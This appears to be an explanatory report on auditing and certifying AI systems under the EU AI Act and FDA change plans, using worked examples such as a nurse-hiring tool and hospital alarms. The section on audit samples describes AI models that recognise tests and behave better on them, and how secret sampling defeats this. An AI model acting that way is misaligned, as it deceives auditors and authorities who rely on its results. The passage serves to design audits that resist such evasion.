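The provider writes a list of items, sets a pass mark for most of them and checks the system against the list. Checking weekly does not improve a badly chosen item. If the hiring company leaves scanned CVs out of its sample, 52 weekly checks will miss failures on those CVs just as one yearly check would.

The rules for writing the list also allow important matters to be left out. ETSI accepts a requirement only if someone can derive a metric from it, so the list could omit whether recruiters really think about the tool's advice. A risk the provider accepts "is not part of the assessment", so the provider could remove an awkward item by accepting the risk.

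Frequent checks can catch faults that would go unnoticed between traditional audits, which typically take place every six to twelve months, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS. In its announcement of the method, ETSI (2026) said that providers and auditors could detect non-conformities "in real time", though the delay depends on the schedule the provider chooses. ETSI also requires the provider to link every result to its metric, risk and original requirement, so an auditor can see whether the provider relaxed a limit shortly before the system would have exceeded it.

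Software can produce much of this trail. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes auditors who ask for proof and receive evidence six months old. The paper extends OSCAL, a standard format for describing security controls, so that software generates compliance evidence while a model trains. Its tests covered a credit-scoring model and a system that outlines structures in medical images.

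### Declaring easier conditions

Once a certificate depends on measurements, a company has a reason to improve the figures whether or not the system gets better. deVadoss analyses several ways to do this and proposes a remedy for each. All his numerical evidence comes from simulations with invented conditions, and he did not test any AI model or live system.

Suppose 20% of the hiring tool's real applications are scanned CVs, which it reads badly, but the provider declares 10%. deVadoss would compare this favourable declaration with the applications that later arrive and base the penalty on the quadratic score. To score one application, the authority takes the declared share of each category, subtracts 1 from the share for the application's own category, squares the results and adds them up.

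| Declared share of scans | Score for an ordinary CV | Score for a scan | Average when 20% are scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (true) | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.34 |
| 0% | 0 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

The true declaration has the lowest average score. The extra penalty grows with the square of the error, so an error of 10 percentage points adds 0.02 and one of 20 points adds 0.08. Very small lies therefore add almost no penalty, and deVadoss proves that under ordinary conditions no finite penalty makes complete honesty the most profitable choice. The penalty can still limit how much a company gains by lying.

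In his simulations, 421 of 500 systems had a true failure rate above the 5% limit. With no penalty, companies that skewed their declarations in their own favor got these systems certified 46% of the time. When the penalty was the score multiplied by ten times the value of a certificate, this fell to 0.2%, the same as with honest declarations.

The formula as written would also charge honest companies. If a certificate is worth €100,000, the multiplier is €1 million, and a provider that truthfully declares 20% scans pays €320,000. A real company would decline to apply on those terms, which the simulation doesn't allow. An authority could fix this by refunding the charge that a perfect declaration would have incurred. The honest provider would then pay nothing, and the same provider would pay €20,000 if it declared 10% instead.

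The authority also has to see the real traffic, for which deVadoss suggests using the logs of cloud platforms and app stores. He doesn't resolve the problem that a system can change its own traffic. If applicants learn that the tool reads scans badly and stop submitting scans, the provider's declaration becomes wrong even though it was honest.

### Audit samples that the system cannot recognise

AI models can behave differently when they recognise a test. To prevent this from distorting an audit, deVadoss proposes that an auditor secretly choose the sample from real traffic in advance:

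1. Before the first application arrives, the auditor picks 400 of the next 10,000 positions at random.
2. The auditor publishes a digital fingerprint of the list, which does not reveal the numbers but would expose any later change to them.
3. The tool processes all 10,000 applications as usual.
4. Independent reviewers judge the 400 results.
5. The auditor publishes the list, and anyone can check it against the fingerprint.

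The tool cannot treat the 400 applications differently because nothing distinguishes them when it handles them. deVadoss calculates the effect for a system that fails 6% of the time when the limit is 5%. If the system recognises every audit case and makes 60% fewer errors on those cases, a separate audit certifies it 74% of the time. If it recognises only half of them, the audit certifies it 9% of the time. With the secret sample, it is certified 0.2% of the time.

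The same 400 results could show how well a certifier predicted the failure rate, so an authority could also use them to decide which certifiers to trust. But the method works only if reviewers can determine the right answer afterwards, as they can for a nursing registration but not for a loan the lender refused. The reviewers must also be independent, and the system must not be able to observe their work before it acts. deVadoss acknowledges that a company that controls the reviewers can still corrupt the result.

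### Starting again with a fresh error allowance

Each test at 95% confidence allows a 5% chance of error, so a company that can keep resubmitting a system exactly at the limit has up to a 71% chance of passing at least once in 24 attempts. It could get a similar advantage by splitting one product into many and testing each separately.

deVadoss compares three ways to control this. In his simulation, each company enters 24 times. Each entry has a 70% chance of being an acceptable system and is otherwise exactly at the limit.

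| Rule | Acceptable systems certified | Companies with at least one false certificate | False certificates as a share of all certificates (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 5% allowance each time | 94% | 23% | 1.6% |
| Half the previous allowance each time | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Allowance that shrinks after a failed test and grows after a pass | 92% | 34% | 2.7% |

Halving the allowance prevents nearly all false certificates, but after about 15 entries even good systems have almost no chance of passing. deVadoss says the adjustable allowance keeps certification possible while limiting the share of certificates that are false. But in this simulation it did slightly worse than starting afresh on every measure in the table. Its advantage is a guarantee that also holds when most entries are bad, a case the simulation does not include. An authority should find out who tends to re-enter before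 choosing a rule.

For companies with several products, deVadoss proposes a shared error budget. The authority might allow a company a total error chance of 5%, which the company could divide equally among ten products at 0.5% each, or split into 2.3% for its most important product and 0.3% for each of the others. The overall guarantee is the same either way, and a company no longer gains a new allowance by splitting a product. A smaller share requires a larger test, as in the earlier calculation for ten groups of applicants. The authority also has to know which company is behind each product, or a provider could get a new budget by setting up a subsidiary.

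### When the count leaves out the fallback

Suppose a new CV template raises the hiring tool's miss rate to 1.5%, while recruiters who read every CV miss 0.5%. For every 1,000 applications with a valid registration, switching the tool off prevents ten misses but takes recruiters 50 hours, at three minutes per CV. At €40 an hour, that costs €2,000, or €200 for each miss prevented. This may well be worth it, but an authority that counts only missed registrations would not take the cost into account.

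deVadoss simulated a system whose failure rate jumped from 2% to 20% halfway through 2,000 tasks. Monitoring and withdrawal cut the average number of failures from 220 to 41. Yet if handling a task by the fallback cost a fifth as much as a failure, the total loss rose from 220 to 229. He therefore wants companies to disclose how many cases go to the fallback and what each costs.

Combining misses and review hours into a single cost requires putting a price on a nurse's lost chance of a job. The employer pays for the recruiters' time but a miss harms the nurse, so the employer has a reason to exaggerate the cost of the fallback. An authority could avoid this by publishing the two figures separately and letting readers weigh them.

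### How independent an audit is

Many of these remedies require someone independent to choose the sample or judge the results. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, replace the usual yes-or-no judgment of independence with grades from 0 to 3. Two of their three scales are:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What kind of evidence the auditor has |
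|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team reviews itself | The AI agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team with the same managers | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited company pays | Logs whose fingerprints an outside witness holds, so later changes show |
| 3 | An organisation that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access | Records from protected hardware, which are also hard to fake when first made |

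The third scale covers the technology that the auditor and the audited system share, such as a model family or safety filter. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, so ETSI's self-assessment path gets 0. If the provider hires a certification body but supplies the evidence from logs it controls, the grade is at most 1. This is harsh, since the provider's logs may be accurate, but it is correct because hiring a better auditor does not make the evidence harder to alter.

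When one AI system checks another, the two may miss the same faults if they share technology. Suppose each misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 4% of the time, but if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 12%. By the formula used earlier for CVs from the same agency, ten AI checkers with this correlation are worth fewer than two independent ones, so adding more of the same kind helps little. A recruiter or a simple text search for registration numbers would be a more useful addition.

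Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, using a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The figure depends on values they chose, including an assumption that 90% of the misses by an AI auditor from the same model family have a shared cause, so it illustrates the risk but does not measure how well real audits perform.

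Authentic evidence can also be incomplete. They cite a study of 3,413 public web addresses in which the operators had to exclude 82 because their tool might have read only part of the page. A digital fingerprint of such a record would be valid, but only for the part the tool had read. They propose that every important record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it left out. With those details, a reader of ACME's leak report could have interpreted the 0.3%.

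Independent evidence can also change how much a provider spends on safety. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model a vendor that controls much of the evidence and a customer that would find it expensive to switch. The customer gains little by finding faults, so it monitors less. The vendor then meets the visible documentation requirement and does less to prevent harm than would be best for society. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance.

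In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. It falls to 37% when switching is expensive and there are no independent audits, to 27% when switching is cheap, and to zero when strong independent audits are added. These numbers are invented and do not predict the effect of any real reform. But the argument fits the hospital group, which would have to retrain its recruiters and rebuild its records to replace the tool. Burnat and Davidson also find that liability for actual harm gives the vendor a reason to prevent harm even when outsiders cannot inspect the vendor's evidence.

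### Who can see the data and stop the system

ETSI specifies different documents for each group. Their powers to act come from the AI Act:

| Party | What ETSI's method gives it | What it can do under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | All documents and results | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system |
| Assessment body | Requirements, test protocols, results and audit logs | Suspend or withdraw a certificate it issued |
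| Authority | Status, deviations and the legal requirements they concern | Order correction, withdrawal or recall |
| Deployer | Dashboards and alerts | Stop using the system |
| Affected person | Public summaries | Complain to an authority |

An authority would therefore receive less evidence by default than an assessment body. The Act entitles it to demand technical documentation, the data used for development and, on a reasoned request, logs that the provider controls. But an authority that sees only "conformant" in ACME's leak report would not know that it had a reason to ask for more.

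The hospital group can act fastest, since it needs nobody's permission to stop using the tool. Under Article 26, it must stop using it if it has reason to consider that the tool presents a risk. To use this power well, the group should insist on a contract that lets it see the reviewed samples as well as the dashboard, and that requires the provider to notify it whenever the provider changes a limit.

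National market surveillance authorities can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming a national contact point, the Commission's list had entries for only eight of the 27 member states. The Act also requires member states to give their authorities adequate money, staff and technical resources (artificialintelligenceact.eu), but designating an authority does not show that it has them.

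The position is somewhat clearer for general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises itself. Since 2 August it has been able to evaluate them, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement.

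Continuous reporting could increase the authorities' workload. Suppose a national authority receives weekly results for 1,000 high-risk systems, and each week 2% of them are non-compliant. If an inspector needs two days to investigate each case, the 20 cases take 40 working days. Five inspectors have only 25 working days between them each week, so the backlog grows even if there are no false alarms. The authority would need to rank the alarms by likely harm. It would also need to randomly check some systems reported as compliant, or providers would soon learn that they can avoid inspection by reporting compliance.

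deVadoss would shift some of this work to cloud platforms, app stores, payment companies and insurers, which could demand a current record before they serve a provider. A cloud platform could block a system as soon as its claim expired, far faster than an authority could issue an order. But some cloud companies also sell AI models that compete with the ones they would be checking, and deVadoss leaves open who would supervise them.

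## Changing an approved system without starting again

The claim about the hiring tool covers release 4.2, with its prompts, its settings and one version of the general-purpose model it calls. Suppose the provider edits the prompts every month and retrains the ranking network every quarter, while the model's supplier issues two new versions a year. That makes 18 versions of the tool a year, or about one every three weeks. A four-month shadow trial of each version would end long after the next version had replaced it. Refusing all updates is no safer, because the tool would still not recognise nursing registrations that became valid after its release.

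### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after market entry that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined and assessed at the outset and described in the technical documentation.

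CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) traces the concept to general EU product law. (CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series.) Under the Commission's guide to that law, a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect, so a new assessment can be much shorter than the first.

A hospital alarm can illustrate how the rule classifies real changes. The alarm estimates adult patients' risk of deteriorating and uses a purchased language model to read nurses' notes. Its technical file describes a planned retraining every quarter on the latest records. Each new version must catch at least 60% of deteriorations, and at least 30% of its alerts must be correct.

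| Change | New assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly retraining, and the new version meets both limits | Probably not | The provider planned and assessed it |
| Use on children | Yes | The intended purpose changes |
| Alert threshold lowered from a 15% risk to 10% | Depends on the file | The provider may or may not have assessed that setting |
| The supplier replaces the language model without notice | Unknown until someone tests it | Nobody planned it, and it may affect compliance |

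A change to the alarm threshold is hard to assess because the code and training data stay the same. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate. At the old setting, the alarm flags 100 patients, 40 of them correctly. At the new setting, it flags 200, 48 of them correctly. It catches eight more patients, but the share of correct alerts falls from 40% to 24%, which is below the limit in the file. If the hospital makes such a change itself and the change is substantial, the hospital becomes the provider under Article 25 and takes on all the provider's duties.

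Extending a system to a new group of people is easy to classify only when the file clearly excludes that group. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it for every job it advertises. The tool still ranks external applicants, so its purpose has expanded within one listed use, and CERRE finds no clear threshold for when such an expansion becomes substantial. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines.

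The alarm's provider could handle the supplier's update with a contract that fixes the version of the language model until the provider has tested the next one. It might also write into its file that it will adopt any newer version that passes a stated test. It is uncertain whether this would count as a planned change. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail such a change needs. A plan this broad is questionable because it relies on one test to catch every fault in what might be a completely different model.

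The provider of a hiring tool decides whether its own change is substantial, and it has a financial incentive to decide that it isn't. Older tools also have a transitional exemption that ends with a significant design change, so a company may prefer to leave a known weakness alone. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rule because it thinks providers would otherwise avoid improving their systems. That is a fair point, but this reading also suits the companies behind the series.

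### Whether it is still the same system

The rule assumes that people can tell when an updated system has become a different one. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a case where they cannot agree. A hospital uses software to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of a respiratory disease that mostly affects older people, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints for age and changes the explanations that doctors see. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. The provider calls it the same system because its accuracy stays stable, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

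Under Ferrario's test, a system remains the same if it keeps its function, the list of requirements it has to meet and the degree to which it meets them. The fairness constraints and new explanations changed the triage system's requirements, so it fails the test unless the provider had planned for those changes. This test is better than accuracy alone, but if it is applied literally, a system that improves also becomes a new one. Ferrario also combines how well a system meets each requirement into a single level, which can hide a decline. If the software gets worse at recognising urgent cases among people over 80 but its explanations get better, the combined level may not change.

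He finds a bigger gap in how the Act treats copies. The provider has licensed the triage system to twelve institutions, and once one hospital's engineers have altered their copy, it is unclear whether test results from the other eleven still apply to it. The Act has no criterion for deciding whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same system, and largely leaves that to sectoral rules and standards.

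An update can also be clearly lawful and still leave users wrong about when to trust the system. Doctors learn when to trust an alarm from experience, but they gained that experience with the old version. If the old and new versions are each wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients, but never about the same patient, they are equally accurate and disagree about 200 patients. A doctor who knew the old version's weak spots would now be cautious about the wrong patients.

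In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the title term for cases where users cannot say why the same input produces a different output after an update. They consider it unacceptable to tell clinicians nothing, but announcing every change would overwhelm them. They propose disclosure thresholds adjusted to the reader. The alarm's provider might log every change for auditors but notify nurses only when, say, more than 2% of patients would move between "flagged" and "not flagged". Someone still has to choose that threshold, and even a few changed alerts can matter a great deal if they all concern patients with the same illness.

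### The American change plan

In the United States, a device maker can ask the FDA to authorise future changes together with the device. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely effects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that it also covers labelling, quality-system duties and the changes that still need a new application. The FDA's December 2024 edition set out the same three parts in detail. Suppose a company wants to sell the kidney model from the Toronto silent trials in the United States. Its plan might look like this:

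| Part | What the FDA recommends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific changes that the maker can test, how often they will happen, whether software makes them automatically and whether every site gets the same version | Retrain once a year to add new ultrasound machines; staff approve each version; all hospitals receive it |
| Modification protocol | Rules for data, retraining, performance tests and the update itself, with pass limits fixed beforehand | Test on 200 obstructed kidneys from children who are not in the training data; show with 95% confidence that the model flags at least 90% |
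| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, and how the tests control the risks | The model might get worse on older machines, so test those separately |

Next year the retrained model flags 190 of the 200 obstructed kidneys. The detection rate is 95%, with a lower confidence bound of about 91.6%, which meets the limit. If the update also passes on the older machines, the company can install it without a new application. If the model had flagged only 186, the rate would have been 93% and the lower bound just over 89%, so the company could not have used the plan to release it. The FDA would treat a release that missed the limit as a deviation, which generally makes a device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law and can lead to seizure or an injunction.

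Suppose the company also retrains the model to find blocked kidneys in adults. The plan would not cover this change, even if the model scored perfectly in tests, because changes under a plan must stay within the device's intended use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* likewise says the 2025 guidance gives no blanket permission for new uses, unrestricted replacement of the model or learning without supervision. A plan can cover a specific subgroup of the patients for whom the FDA already authorised the device, for example after the maker has collected more data on that subgroup.

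Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has had an update of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data, and the protocol required a check that no subgroup did worse than under the previous version.

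The FDA also recommends that the label tell users the device has such a plan. After each change, the maker should update the label to describe the device's current performance, the data behind the change and how users will be informed. Where applicable, the protocol should include a plan for monitoring the device in real use. The protocol is also the natural place to define when the maker will roll back to the old version, and to show that it can. A rollback fails if the update has converted the hospital's database to a new format, or if the supplier has retired the old language model.

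EU device law has no direct equivalent yet. A proposed reform would introduce change plans, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that they would cover only changes the manufacturer can anticipate when submitting its application, and that developers of innovative AI devices often cannot anticipate changes at that stage.

### How many makers use a plan

Very few AI devices authorised by the FDA have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) so far. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023.

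| What the plans reported | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How the maker will notify users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

About 12 of the 43 plans therefore lacked at least one element in the public documents. The study concerns public reporting, so the FDA may have received parts that the public did not. But a hospital has to decide from the public documents whether next year's version will still suit its patients. Among the plans that described notification, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, 33% on a notice in the software and 30% on writing to customers directly. Over half used at least two methods. A changed label is the easiest to overlook, since few doctors reread the instructions for software they use every day.

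Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. Uptake may be low partly because the FDA did not issue final guidance until December 2024, and partly because many makers do not intend to change their models. *AEGIS* describes marketed AI devices as generally locked after authorisation. The 5.4% figure does not show how many of the 43 makers have used their plans, or whether patients benefited.

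### What to repeat after a change

Neither legal system gives an engineer a list of tests to rerun. The methods in the earlier sections suggest one, in the form of six questions to answer before installing the new version:

1. Does the change alter what the system is for, who uses it or whom it affects? If so, carry out a full assessment.
2. Did the original file describe the change and set limits for it? If not, and the change could affect compliance, carry out a full assessment.
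3. Which proofs depend on the part that changed? Repeat those.
4. Could any output be different? If so, run the old and new versions side by side in shadow mode.
5. Will the normal pattern of inputs, scores or alerts move? If so, record a new monitoring baseline and keep the old one.
6. Which other systems use the outputs? Check those too.

The provider will often need the results of questions 3 and 4 before it can answer question 2. Applied to some typical changes, the procedure gives these answers:

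| Change | Proof | Shadow test | Monitoring baseline | Full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix to the code that sends rejection letters | Repeat for that code | Brief check | Keep | No |
| Planned retraining of the ranking network | Repeat for the network | Yes | New | No, if it meets the planned limits |
| New version of the general-purpose model | Keep proofs about the surrounding code | Yes | New | If unplanned and it could affect compliance |
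| Lower alert threshold | Keep, unless a proof mentions the threshold | Recalculate from the old log | New for alerts | If outside the assessed range |
| New patient group | Check that the proved set of inputs covers them | Yes, on the new group | New | Yes |

Proofs about ordinary software stay valid the longest. If the hiring company changes its language model, it doesn't have to prove again that no rejection letter is sent without a recruiter's approval. A proof about the ranking network stops applying as soon as retraining changes the network's weights, but a verifier may need only seconds or minutes to redo the proof if the network is small.

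The shadow test takes the most work, but running both versions on the same cases greatly reduces it. Suppose the old and new hiring tools read the same 3,640 CVs and disagree on only 12 about whether the applicant lists a valid registration. One version must be wrong in each of those cases, so a reviewer can compare the two by reading 12 CVs in 36 minutes instead of all 3,640 in 182 hours. If the old version was wrong eight times and the new one four, there is no sign that the update made things worse. The comparison cannot reveal registrations that both versions miss. For those, the provider has to rely on the original trial, and can do so only while applications still resemble the ones in that trial.

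The hospital may not need new cases to test a lower alert threshold. If the earlier shadow log recorded every risk score as well as the alerts, an analyst can count how many patients the new threshold would have flagged. However, the log cannot show how nurses will react to twice as many alerts.

Some companies test updates by giving the new version to a random share of live users. CERRE warns that, for a high-risk system, this could count as deploying the modified system, which would require the assessment first. That argument is weaker if the new version runs in the background and applicants still receive the old version's results. Even so, this may count as testing under real-world conditions, which has its own rules.

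After the switch, the provider should restart its sequential alarm, because the old version's good results would otherwise delay a warning about the new one. However, every restart brings a new 5% risk of a false alarm.

### Measuring distance from the approved version

These six questions help only when somebody knows that something has changed. For robots, *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes treating the state that a certifier approved as a region of acceptable behaviour and continuously measuring how far the robot's behaviour has moved outside it. An unannounced update would then show up through its effects.

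Eide and Holt distinguish four kinds of deviation: the model behaves differently, the robot's tested abilities (such as noticing people) decline, its performance at work slips, or its surroundings no longer resemble those in which it passed its tests. For the first three, they prescribe narrowing what the robot may do, re-evaluating it and, if necessary, suspending or revoking its authorisation. For gradual change in the surroundings, they prescribe recertification or a revised description of the permitted conditions, because the robot has not changed and the old baseline no longer fits.

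The distinction helps with diagnosis, but the responses should overlap more. Suppose a warehouse robot passed its tests when people were present in 5% of the aisles, and that figure has since gradually risen to 20%. If recertification takes three months, the robot would run at full speed in untested conditions for that time, with only its emergency limits as protection. A temporary speed limit would reduce the risk in the meantime with little disruption.

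Other parts of the scheme would improve any retesting procedure. A bad reading counts only once a second reading or a sensor check confirms it, so a faulty sensor cannot permanently restrict a good robot. Any confirmed failure becomes a compulsory case in the next certification test. A confirmed deviation automatically narrows the robot's authority, which only people can widen again. Eide and Holt also distinguish withdrawing a robot's authority from stopping it, since a robot that halts halfway through lifting a patient could injure them.

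A suspended robot returns to service in stages. First, a person confirms each consequential action. The paper calls this shadow mode, though it is closer to the human approval described earlier. A supervised trial and an audit follow. A robot whose authorisation was revoked must also pass the full certification again. The paper argues that if robots had no way to return to service, operators would have a reason to hide problems.

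All this is still a design. Eide and Holt have no operating data or tested limits, and they have not fully specified how to calculate the distance. They call the lack of empirical validation the most important gap. A hospital could adopt the rule about confirmed failures now, but it should not rely on the automatic triggers until someone has measured how often they miss a fault or raise a false alarm.

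### When small changes add up

A provider can pass the checks on every update and still end up with a system that would not have been approved at the start. Suppose the hiring tool starts with a 0.3% rate of missed registrations, and the plan accepts any update that is at most 0.1 percentage points worse than the previous version. Five updates, each 0.1 points worse, would bring the rate to 0.8%, above the 0.5% limit.

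Comparing each update with a fixed limit, or with the version originally assessed, prevents small declines from adding up over successive updates. Fibresolve's protocol keeps the original targets for overall accuracy, but its subgroup check compares the update with the previous version. If later updates follow the same rule, results for one group of patients could decline a little each time. US law has a similar safeguard for new devices that rely on their similarity to an existing one. According to the FDA, the maker must compare the new device with the existing one as it was before any changes made under a plan, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version in a new application.

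A system's purpose can shift gradually, as its performance can. The retailer might extend its hiring tool from shop assistants to supervisors, then managers, then head office, and regard each step as too small to count. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic review of whether a series of minor updates has together become a substantial modification, though it adds that this should be weighed against the burden. A yearly check of the hiring tool's current version on 3,640 fresh CVs would take 182 hours, the same as the original trial, which is a modest amount of work for a tool that has changed 18 times.

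A review of one product can still miss how a change to it affects other products. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another, from a different company, to monitor them afterwards. The second sets more sensitive alarms for patients whom the first classifies as high-risk. Suppose an update covered by the first system's change plan makes it more accurate and reduces its high-risk group from 200 of every 1,000 patients to 150. Fifty fewer patients in every 1,000 now get the more sensitive alarms, although nobody has altered the alarm system and neither company has made a substantial modification. The hospital may be the only party that can see both systems, so its contracts need to require advance notice of such updates, and it has to retest the two systems together itself.
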